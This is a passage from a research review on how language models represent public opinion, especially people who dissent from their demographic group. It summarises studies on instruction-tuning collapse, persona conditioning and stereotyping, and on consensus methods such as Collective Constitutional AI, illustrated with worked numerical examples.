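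The base model was closer to people's answers in every comparison. When scores are converted to OpinionQA's scale and averaged over the seven conditions, the base models scored 0.85 to 0.86 and their trained versions 0.77 to 0.81. Spreading the answers evenly over the options would have scored 0.81, so the base models captured some information about people's opinions, while two of the three trained models did worse than an even spread. The trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' replies were, even at a setting meant to increase variety.

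The trained models usually did better when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked them to estimate how many people would choose each option. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only this way, scored about 0.91 on the same scale. A trained model can therefore estimate fairly well how many people dissent and still hardly ever give the dissenting answer as its own.

In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people disagreed. The effect changed sign at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split), which is roughly a 76–24 split on a question with two answers. The invented population's 63–37 split is well above that threshold, at 0.95, but a question on which only 5% hold Z is well below it, at 0.29. Instruction tuning could therefore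 improve a model's score on the second question while removing Z from its answers.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, produced this kind of collapse deliberately. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that expressed opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models on one side at a time. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. This happened for both sides of all six values, even when the model had initially leaned the other way. The experiment shows that the favoured side depends on the training signal, but because the training data were one-sided, it doesn't show how far a mixed set of labellers would push a model.

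Models can give equally uniform answers when told whom to imitate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 97% to 100% of the American personas simulated with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer on three of five Pew questions.

### Whether models still favour the same groups

The political lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's feedback-trained models has persisted in newer models. *POW* (2025), which maps the political positions models take by default and those they will express, places most defaults on the left and liberal side. Later models from most providers leaned further that way. But a modest amount of extra training can change the lean. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated OpinionQA after fine-tuning models on politically coded text. Models trained on left-coded text about the economy matched left-leaning respondents better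 than right-leaning ones by about 0.07, and left-coded text about music had a similar effect. With right-coded economic text, the gap nearly disappeared.

There is less support for a lasting shift towards the opinions of educated and wealthy people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the OpinionQA method to seven open reward models, using an exponential formula to turn their scores for the options into a distribution. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups by how well they were matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with little formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high.

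Base models had matched much the same groups best in 2023. This may be because these respondents' answers are spread more evenly across the options, which would make them the easiest to match for any model that doesn't strongly favor one option. A reward model's match with a group also may not carry over to a chatbot, because the training that follows removes most of the spread in answers.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with those of individual human raters in four datasets. The raters' race, gender and education had little effect on how often the models agreed with them. At most, a model was about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than with another, and the group with higher agreement changed from dataset to dataset.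 White raters, for example, agreed with the models more often about offensiveness but less often about toxicity. Disagreement among the raters was a far stronger predictor than demographics. The more they disagreed about a text, the less often a model agreed with any one of them.

Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they combined all non-White raters into one category and did not test age, religion or ideology. But their results are consistent with the small gaps by race and sex in OpinionQA, and suggest that a single label is least suitable for people who disagree with other raters, whatever their group.

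The 2023 finding with the best recent support is therefore that training concentrates a model's answers. Most models also still lean left. None of these newer experiments repeats the 60-group comparison on a current chatbot, so the low scores for older and widowed people come from models that are now several generations old.

### Everyday requests

Pew asks for opinions directly, which chatbot users do only some of the time. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied 60 ordinary requests, such as help with writing or travel. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. For each request, a participant chose among four responses: two expressing opposite values, one balanced response and a model's default reply.

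The main analysis used two dimensions that political scientists had derived from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's choices centred on the balanced responses, but in every country a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the replies on the same dimensions. In English, the models' replies were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their scores covered only 41% of people's.

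Even that figure is an overestimate, because it counts everyone who scores at or beyond the models' lowest scores on both dimensions, including people more secular or self-expressive than any model. But some of the extra variation among people is probably noise. Each participant saw a third of the requests, so a person's score on one dimension rests on roughly seven choices, whereas a model's score covers every relevant request. This noise would spread people's scores out, but it would not explain why the models cluster in one corner while people centre on the middle.

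Models' answers are similarly narrow even on questions that don't involve values. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were *oak*. The models' choices were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories.

Narrow replies also limit what developers can learn from labellers, who normally choose among a few model-written replies. In 60–80% of cases, four replies from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values. A labeller who would have preferred such a reply had no way to show it, just as members of group A could not vote for W when the survey offered only X and Y. Balancing the panel by religion or age would not have helped. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help either, but asking one model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets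 containing a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival reply from 30% to 53%.

### A perfect total with the groups reversed

A model could match a population's distribution of opinions exactly and still misrepresent every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps the levels of support in two groups of equal size, 80% in one and 20% in the other. On OpinionQA's scale, this model scores a perfect 1 against the population but 0.4 against each group.

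A model can swap the two groups' figures only if it adapts its answers to the person it is addressing or speaking for. A model that answers everyone alike and favours the option half the time scores 1 overall and 0.7 against each group, and no single distribution can score above 0.7 against both.

Wu and Bodhwani's example shows only that a reversal is mathematically possible, but models do reverse real differences. *Necessary for What?* (2026) analyses Pew data in which Roman Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. Seven models that were given the respondents' religion put atheists above Catholics. Models did much better on differences by household income, reversing fewer than one in ten of the clear ones.

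Errors are easiest to miss in small groups. Suppose group B has four times as many people as group A. If a model understated support for X by 5 points in B and overstated it by 20 points in A, the errors would cancel out in the combined average.

### The right shares, the wrong people

Checking every group separately would expose these errors, but a model can get a group's shares right and still be wrong about its members. Suppose 130 of the 200 people in group A hold X and 70 hold Y, and a model predicting each person's view assigns X to 130 people and Y to 70. Its score for the group is a perfect 1, even if the 130 people assigned X include all 70 who hold Y. In that case, the model would be wrong about 140 of the 200 members, including every dissenter. Even if it assigned the same number of Xs and Ys at random, it would be wrong about 91 members on average.

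These mistakes are harmless in an estimate of opinion in A, because the estimate depends only on the total. They matter when a system acts on its predictions about individuals, for example by filling in the votes of people who missed a consultation or choosing which arguments to show each user.

A model can also match a subgroup's answers to each question while misstating how those answers combine. Suppose a second question offers the options V and U, and the 130 members of A who hold X all choose V while the 70 dissenters all choose U. If a model gets both questions' shares right but draws each answer independently, about 91 of 200 simulated members would hold a combination that nobody in A holds. Only about 25 would dissent on both questions, instead of 70. Independent draws would therefore break up most of the dissenters' opinion cluster.

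Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem using 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They had six models simulate people with given attributes, then matched each real respondent to the simulated person with the most similar answers. They divided the distance within which 95% of respondents had a match by the same distance when real respondents were matched to each other. A value of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as a second human sample would be, and higher values mean that more of the unusual respondents have no close match.

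| How the simulated people were produced | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, corrected to match each question's answer shares | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also used links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

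The last two methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents they were trying to match. Larger models and longer reasoning helped in some cases, but no setting they tested did as well as the statistical model. Correcting the answer shares closed only part of the gap. In some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, the simulated people mostly gave typical sets of answers, so only respondents with common combinations of views had close counterparts.

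## What demographic conditioning does to people who disagree with their group

A model can't identify a group's dissenters from the social attributes used in demographic conditioning. Suppose its only information about someone is that they belong to group A, where 130 people hold X and 70 hold Y. It can always answer X, the most common view, or pick an answer at random with a 65% chance of X.

| How the model answers for members of A | Right about all 200 | Right about the 130 holders of X | Right about the 70 dissenters |
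|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Random draws at the true rates | 54.5% | 65% | 35% |

The 54.5% is 0.65² + 0.35². A developer who compares the two methods by accuracy about individuals will choose the first, which is wrong about every dissenter. Random draws don't identify the dissenters either, since they assign Y to about 70 people, of whom only 24 or 25 hold it. But they keep Y among the group's answers at the right frequency.

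A score that uses the model's whole probability distribution avoids this incentive. If a model gives X a probability of 65%, its average log loss for members of A is 0.93 bits. If it gives X 99%, the average rises to 2.33 bits, because its loss on each dissenter is 6.6 bits. Researchers who score only the most likely answer will give the model 65% accuracy in both cases.

Group-level scores can hide a similar loss. Santurkar and colleagues raised alignment scores slightly by telling models which group to answer for, but this may not have helped everyone in each group. Suppose a model always answers Y, which scores 0.35 against group A. If conditioning makes it always answer X for A, its score rises to 0.65. It now matches the 130 members of A who hold X, but no longer matches the 70 who hold Y. If it still answers Y for group B, the number of people it misrepresents across both groups falls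 from 370 to 310, and all 310 disagree with the majority of their own group.

### Personas with an atypical view

Studies of demographic conditioning usually compare a model with a group's average or its spread of answers, without looking at dissenters separately. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested how models represent dissenters more directly, by giving them personas that combine a social label with an opinion unusual for people with that label. They call these personas incongruous. One example is a political liberal who wants more military spending. People with such mixed views are common. In a Pew survey, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

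The experiment paired liberals with conservatives, Black people with White people, and men with women. For each pair, Liu and colleagues chose the 20 opinions on which the groups differed most in Pew's polls, so each opinion was typical of one group and atypical of the other. Seven models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six built on Llama 2, then wrote statements from the point of view of someone who held the opinion. Some prompts didn't mention the person's group, some named the group the opinion was typical of, and some named the other group. GPT-4 classified 105,000 statements as supporting either the assigned opinion or its opposite. On a sample of 1,200 statements, its classifications closely matched those of human raters.

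| Pair of groups | No label | Label that fits the opinion | Label that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Black and White people | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Men and women | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The figures are the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion, averaged over the seven models. Because the same opinions appear in every column, the differences come from the labels. A label that fit the opinion hardly changed the results, while one that didn't fit lowered them by about 6 to 16 points. Averaged over the three pairs, incongruous personas scored 9.7 points below congruous ones. In the failures, the model wrote something closer to the opposite view, which was more common in the person's group, even though it had been told what the person thought.

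The largest loss involves political labels, which are partly views themselves. A model told that someone is "liberal" and "wants more military spending" has two conflicting clues about that person's politics. The losses for race and gender are smaller, but they are better evidence about demographic groups. They also varied across models. When the label didn't fit, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 16.5 points on politics but only 1.3 on race and none on gender, whereas the largest Llama 2 chat model lost 9 points on race. All seven models are now several generations old.

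An incongruous persona is also not quite the same as a within-group dissenter, because Liu and colleagues compared each group with its counterpart. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other supported a policy, support would count as incongruous in the second group even though most of its members support the policy. The researchers also prompted for statements that the persona would agree with and other people would not, which may have added to the effect by encouraging the model to emphasize whatever sets a group apart.

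Models trained with RLHF supported the assigned opinion 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for those with only supervised fine-tuning. The gains were largest for opinions associated with liberals and women. But the RLHF models' statements varied up to 58.2% less in meaning, so such a model can reliably express a dissenter's opinion while making all dissenters sound alike. A multiple-choice test would not have shown which opinions a model had difficulty expressing, because models were better at expressing the opinion they had chosen in a multiple-choice version of the question only 51.5% of the time, about as often as chance.

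### Too alike within groups and too different between them

Liu and colleagues told the models what each person thought, which makes the task easier. Conditioning usually supplies only a demographic label, and the model's answers then tend to vary less than those of people in that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, showed this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, and race combined with gender. Participants answered open questions about topics such as immigration, the toxicity of a message, or what it is like to be a woman in America. Four models from 2023 were instructed to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity and answered the same questions, 100 times for each identity and question.

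Every model's simulated answers were less varied than the real ones on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers onto five-point scales, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points in 100 attempts. Models speaking as non-binary people often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored, but they missed complications that real participants mentioned, such as using both "he" and "they".

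Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not solve the problem. GPT-4 became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4, and even then its responses varied less in meaning than people's did, though they varied as much in wording.

Wang and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to training models to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. That explanation is incomplete. The usual training loss is the log loss from the calculation for group A, and a model minimises it by giving X 65%, not 100%. Preference learning, which does favour the most common answer, is a more plausible cause. However, one of the four models was trained on data stripped of responses that moralised or showed signs of alignment, and its answers also lacked variety.

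Their other explanation is that a model may learn about a group from outsiders' words. Text rarely states its author's identity, and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from somebody who isn't blind. A model could therefore accurately learn the range of outsiders' answers instead of the group's own. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. When answering as non-binary people and people with impaired vision, all four models often resembled outsiders imitating these groups more than the groups themselves. For Black men and women, using names typical of the group instead of a label often brought the simulated answers closer to those of real participants.

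This study implies harm to dissenters but doesn't measure it. A model that never uses two of the five points on a scale leaves out everyone who chose them, but the researchers counted distinct answers without checking whose were missing. The comparison also doesn't show that the identity label caused the narrowness, since models give narrow answers without one too. In a separate test of how many distinct ideas a model produced, prompts with no persona usually yielded the fewest. Demographic labels raised the number, but personas that mentioned pets and favourite meals, or star signs, could raise it as much or more.

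*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite problem, over-determination, in which a model makes groups differ too much. The study used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models received a real respondent's attributes and predicted that person's answer. For each question, the researchers calculated what share of the variance in answers lay between groups, for both real and simulated respondents.

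Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. These are the extreme cases, and in both the attribute is itself a set of opinions. For the typical combination of question and attribute, the excess was about 8 percentage points for Sonnet on the American survey and 11 on the international one. Strictly social attributes could also produce large errors. On whether the government should provide for everyone, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while the simulated people differed by 74.

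Chen and colleagues use "flattening" to mean the loss of differences between groups, so they present over-determination as its reverse. Wang and colleagues use the word for the loss of differences within groups, which can happen alongside over-determination. In the invented population, a single change produces both.

| What the model shows | X in group A | X in group B | Variance between groups | Dissenters shown |
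|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real answers | 65% | 30% | 8% | 310 |
| Answers pushed towards each group's modal view | 90% | 10% | 53% | 100 |
| Only the modal views | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

When the model moves each group towards its own modal view, members of the same group look more alike, and the groups look further apart if their modal views differ. If 45% of A and 30% of B held X, Y would be the most common answer in both groups, and the model would erase the difference between them. A model that exaggerates modal views can therefore make groups look too different on one question and identical on another, and it leaves out dissenters on both.

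The share of variance between groups doesn't by itself distinguish these errors. Suppose two equally large groups average 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, and members typically differ from their group's average by one point. About 4% of the variance lies between the groups. If a model keeps both averages but shrinks the typical difference to a fifth of a point, the share rises to 50%, even though the gap between the groups hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues' other figures show that the models did exaggerate gaps. For Sonnet, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one.

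They also compared each model with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar attributes. The table was right 58.9% of the time on the American questions, and no model did better. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right 17–25% of the time when they gave a single answer. The table is a useful check on whether a model adds anything, but a poor target for anyone concerned with dissenters, because it always gives the most common answer and so is wrong about everyone who disagrees with it.

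When Chen and colleagues scored whole distributions, which does reward giving some probability to dissenters' answers, the models still did worse than the table. Neither comparison reports results for dissenters separately, although both surveys record each respondent's answers, which would make this possible.

### Profiles that move a model away from the group

In some cases, demographic conditioning makes a model less like the group as a whole, so it may not serve even the group's typical members. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models as judges of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. The 7,210 texts and the ratings by 971 people came from a 2025 collection by Orlikowski and colleagues. Each model gave a probability for every point on a five-point scale, first without a profile and then with one such as "woman" or "Black". The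 researchers compared both distributions with the ratings of people who fitted the profile, using the same kind of score as OpinionQA, where 1 is a perfect match.

In base models, profiles improved the match with every racial, gender and educational group. In instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles slightly improved the match for White people and men, and worsened it for women, Asian people and, most of all, Black people. The score for Black raters fell by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. These models already matched White raters best without a profile, so conditioning added to an existing disadvantage.

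The size and direction of the shifts suggest that the models were applying a stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings.

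Profiles often improved the match on politeness, but mostly because the models had rated the emails as less polite than people did, so almost any increase helped. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

Occhipinti and colleagues give an example of what can happen to a dissenter. Four women rated a profane comment that criticised laws about women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was told to judge the comment as a woman, it gave the most common answer, "not offensive at all", a probability of 84% and the dissenter's answer, "very offensive", almost none.

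That example covers only one comment and four people. Each text had about six ratings, so very few people from any one group rated it. The overall scores compare distributions and don't identify dissenters. The study shows that profiles can misrepresent groups, but it only implies that dissenters do worse than other members.

### The identity swap that barely mattered

One experiment seems to contradict all this. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) gave Mistral-7B, a small base model from 2023, identities made of two attributes, such as an age band and a political party, and then asked it Pew questions. Replacing the whole identity changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error, and by 3.9% for the instruction-tuned version. A model that hardly responds to identity can't be assuming that identity determines opinion.

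The conflict is real, because most of the identities in this experiment included party or ideology, the kind of attribute that produced the greatest exaggeration in Chen and colleagues' study. Part of the explanation may lie in how Robbani measured the change. The calculation takes the answers given for group A and for group B, compares both with B's real answers, and subtracts one error from the other:

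effect of the swap = distance(answers as A, real B) − distance(answers as B, real B)

This counts only net movement towards the truth. Suppose that 30% of B really hold X, and that a model gives X 50% of the time as a member of A and 10% as a member of B. The swap moves its answers by 40 points, but both are 20 points from the truth, so the measured effect is zero. A model that strongly stereotyped people could therefore appear not to respond to identity. Robbani does report one item on which the movement was small. People aged 18–29 and those aged 50–64 really differed by 11 points, but the model's answers changed by only 1.7 points. The average doesn't show that the movement was also small on the other questions.

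The models also differ. Of the four that Chen and colleagues tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama was the closest in size to Mistral, and it showed the least over-determination when it gave single answers. Its typical excess was about 3 percentage points on both surveys, against 5 and 14 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A small model from 2023 may make less use of the attributes in its prompt. Chen and colleagues' prompts also emphasized the attributes more. They listed up to seven, and the single-answer version told the model to predict the answer "based only on this profile", whereas Robbani's prompts stated two attributes in a sentence or short list.

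The way a model gives its answer matters too. Robbani read the probabilities of the answer letters, while Chen and colleagues asked for a single answer in one version of their prompt and a full distribution in the other. If a model always returns its most likely option, a change from 51% to 49% is enough to reverse the answer. This can't explain the whole conflict, since the exaggeration appeared with both versions of the prompt.

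Newer models do respond to identity in at least some tasks. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models read 600 news headlines as personas that differed in race, gender and age. The models chose words to describe each persona's mood, anger, fear and similar reactions. In 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons between Black and White personas, the Black persona received the more negative reactions. The study measured simulated emotion, not opinion, and had no answers from real people for comparison. The result makes it unlikely that current models ignore identity in general, but it doesn't show how well they represent any group.

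Robbani's finding is therefore best read as a result about one family of small models and one measure. Running the same swap on the models Chen and colleagues tested, and reporting both total and net movement, would settle much of the disagreement.

Robbani also found that Mistral contained more information about groups than its answers showed. At certain points inside the model, the distances between groups correlated with the distances between their real survey answers, at up to 0.63. A simple predictor that read one of these points came 21–31% closer to the groups' real answers than the model's own output did. But averaging other groups' real answers to the same question, with no information about the group itself, came closer still. The predictor had mostly learned how people in general answer a question, and almost nothing about which groups would favour an option more than others.

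A model that ignored identity would not protect dissenters. If it always answered Y, it would match the 70 dissenters in group A by coincidence and miss the 240 in group B.

### Adding attributes

Describing people in more detail helps a model that gives each group's most common answer only if the added attributes single out a subgroup whose most common answer is different. Suppose group A consists of 100 women, 75 of whom hold X, and 100 men, 55 of whom do. Gender is informative, since men are almost twice as likely to dissent. But X is still the most common answer among both women and men, so the model will answer X for everyone and be wrong about the same 70 people as it would be without knowing their gender.

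Two of the 2026 studies found limits of this kind. Chen and colleagues' American profiles contained seven attributes, including party and political views, and the models still couldn't beat the lookup table. In Occhipinti and colleagues' experiment, combining gender with race made the greatest harm worse. On offensiveness, the profile "Black" lowered the match by 0.074 and "Black woman" lowered it by 0.087. The researchers stopped at two attributes because narrower groups had too few raters to compare with. Detailed profiles generally have this problem, because each added attribute leaves fewer real people to check them against.

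Neither result rules out that richer descriptions of other kinds could help. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to demographic prompts and say that fine-tuning or fuller personas might do better.

### Several perspectives for each group

Another approach keeps the groups but doesn't assign each one a single opinion. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate, without using survey answers, how a country's people would answer a question.

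1. A language model picks the attributes that matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional. The method combines their values into groups, such as young women of a certain religion, and removes combinations that the model considers implausible.
2. For each group, a model writes a short persona and then several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
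3. A model estimates the probability of each answer from each perspective. The method averages these estimates within the group, and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on international survey questions from 131 countries, using four open models. Its estimates were 8–26% closer to the real distributions than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that gives each broad community one distribution. The test more relevant to dissenters compared the full method with a version that wrote only one perspective per group. They used individual survey records to work out how the members of about 79% of the groups had answered. Writing several perspectives reduced the average distance from those answers by 29.9%, from 0.381 to 0.267.

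Some of that gain could come from spreading the answers out, regardless of what the perspectives contain, but two results suggest that this doesn't explain all of it. Generating varied viewpoints without demographic groups usually did worse than the full method. On questions where one answer had more than 60% support in a country, the method's estimates stayed about as concentrated as those of competing methods, so the extra variety appeared mainly where people disagreed.

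The method still doesn't measure how many people in a group dissent. It has no data on how common each perspective is, so it gives them all equal weight. If it generated one perspective for X and one for Y, its estimate for group A would be 50–50, which is 15 points from the truth. That is better than the 35-point error of a model that always predicts X, but the method would also estimate 50–50 for a group that split 90–10.

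The step that removes implausible combinations could also remove some that describe real people. A language model may rate a combination of ethnicity and religion as unlikely because it seldom appears in text, and no persona would then represent the perspectives of that small minority. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, as well as the risk that the personas repeat stereotypes.

Even if the method correctly estimated that 35% of group A hold view Y, it could not show whether a particular user is one of them. It can help a developer decide which views an answer should cover, or provide the right proportions for a distributionally pluralistic model, but it is of little use to a system that speaks for one person at a time.

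### The person's own opinions

A model needs information about a person's views to identify her as a dissenter. Suppose, as before, that the 70 dissenters in A all choose U on a second question while the other members choose V. A member's answer of U would then identify her as a dissenter with certainty, which no amount of detail about group A could do. Real opinions are less closely linked, but people's past answers on related subjects still predict their opinions better than their attributes do.

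When Liu and colleagues gave models an opinion to express, a demographic label that didn't fit the opinion made the models less likely to express it, and a label that did fit brought almost no benefit. With those models, a developer who already knew a person's opinion on the question would therefore have done best to leave out her demographic group.

Most systems have a person's opinions on some subjects and must predict the rest, and in that case it is less clear what they should condition on. Hwang and colleagues found that adding demographics and ideology to a person's past opinions raised accuracy by two points. That figure is an average over everyone, so it could hide a gain for typical members of a group and a loss for dissenters. Reporting accuracy separately for typical members and dissenters would test this directly, and would require only the survey answers the researchers already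 had.

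## Whether protecting one kind of minority also protects the other

Developers can ask people for their opinions instead of predicting them. In 2023 two teams invited Americans to propose rules for chatbots and vote on one another's proposals. Both teams looked for proposals that were popular in every group, not just on average. One team grouped participants mainly by social attributes, and the other grouped them by how they had voted.

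Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the assumption behind such methods the bridging hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a statement represents the public if people who otherwise differ endorse it. People can differ in age or race, or in their opinions, and which of these differences a method uses affects whose objections can keep a statement out.

### Lowest support among demographic groups

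In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues used the same process to write each of their policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. OpenAI funded the work.

1. A panel of 250 to 300 people learned about the issue on Remesh, wrote suggestions in their own words and voted on other people's. Nobody could read every suggestion, so software predicted the missing votes.
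2. The researchers ranked the suggestions by their lowest level of agreement in any group. If 80% of women and 60% of men agreed with a suggestion, its score could be no higher than 0.60. GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked suggestions into draft clauses, and the researchers chose between 7 and 15 of them.
3. Experts, such as doctors for the medical policy, revised the draft.
4. A second panel of 250 to 300 people commented on it, and the researchers revised it again.
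5. A third panel of 1,000 people voted on the final version.

Each policy took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000. The second step used groups based on attributes such as age, gender, religion, race and political party. In a footnote, Konya and colleagues say that clusters of people who vote alike could replace these groups.

| Policy | Overall support | Lowest support in any group | Groups with the lowest support |
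|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women, Black people, non-religious people, people with a high-school education or less |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

Religion and party are partly matters of opinion, and groups defined by them gave the lowest support on two of the three policies. Without those groups, the lowest support would be 78% for the policy on conflicts and 73% for the one on vaccines, so support was also broad across groups defined by strictly social attributes.

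These figures could still conceal opposition in a small demographic group. The researchers defined the groups so that each had at least 100 people, which left only three racial categories: White, Black and Other. Hispanic people made up about 7% of the panel, compared with 19% of the population. An objection specific to them would have appeared only in the figure for "Other", diluted by the rest of that group.

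The table also does not show whether the people who withheld support agreed with one another. A quarter of participants did not support the medical policy. If they shared an outlook on other questions too, they could have formed an opinion cluster with almost no support for the policy, even though support was at least 70% in every demographic group.

### Agreement across voting clusters

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran the other consultation to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, a task otherwise done by human labellers.

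For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The recruitment firm could not track race. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this condition had produced poor data. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant or hateful statements, which left 275.

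Polis, the consultation platform, treats the votes as a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis finds the two directions along which the rows differ most, which gives every participant a position on a flat map. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups of people who are close together. Here it produced two clusters, of 708 and 386 people. The total of 1,094 is more than the stated number of participants.

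Each statement's score, known as group-aware consensus, is the product of the clusters' estimated rates of agreement:

score = (share of the first cluster that agrees) × (share of the second cluster that agrees)

With agreement of 90% and 80%, for instance, the score is 0.72. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic already used. This put the cut-off at 0.723, and merging similar statements left 75 principles.

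Every statement above the cut-off had at least 72.3% estimated agreement in both clusters, since neither share can exceed 1. A statement with equal agreement in both clusters needed 85% in each. The estimates were fairly rough, because 38,252 votes on 275 statements average at most 139 per statement. The smaller cluster would have cast about 49 of those if its members voted as often as everyone else.

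### The same votes under both groupings

Suppose the invented population of 1,000 people votes on a statement of X, and their votes on many other questions divide them into clusters of 400 and 600. Of the 370 people who hold X, 340 are in the smaller cluster and 30 are in the larger one.

| How people are grouped | Agreement in each group | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B | 65% and 30% | 0.30 | 0.195 |
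| Voting clusters of 400 and 600 | 85% and 5% | 0.05 | 0.0425 |

The clusters show that one part of the population overwhelmingly accepts X and another overwhelmingly rejects it. Dividing people into demographic groups A and B hides this split because both groups contain many people from each cluster, so X appears to have some support everywhere.

X fails by any reasonable standard here, but whether a statement passes can also depend on the grouping. Suppose 880 people agree with another statement and the 120 who don't are all in the smaller cluster, with 24 of them in A and 96 in B. Agreement is 88% in both demographic groups, for a product of 0.77. It is 70% in the smaller cluster and 100% in the larger one, for a product of 0.70. With the cut-off at 0.723, the statement would pass under the demographic grouping and fail under the cluster grouping.

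The reverse can happen when a demographic group is small and shares an objection. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 people are blind, and the proposed rule is that a chatbot should answer with a diagram whenever it can. Only 4 of the 40 agree with the rule, compared with 95% of everyone else. The blind participants vote like the larger cluster on most other questions, so all 40 belong to it.

| How people are grouped | Agreement in each group | Minimum | Product |
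|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people and everyone else | 10% and 95% | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Voting clusters of 400 and 600 | 95% and 89% | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The rule would easily pass a test based on voting clusters. If all the objectors were in one cluster, it would take 111 of them in the smaller cluster, or 167 in the larger one, to bring the product below 0.723. Polis is also unlikely to give the 40 blind people their own cluster, because they differ from their neighbours on one statement out of many, and a two-dimensional map keeps only the largest differences.

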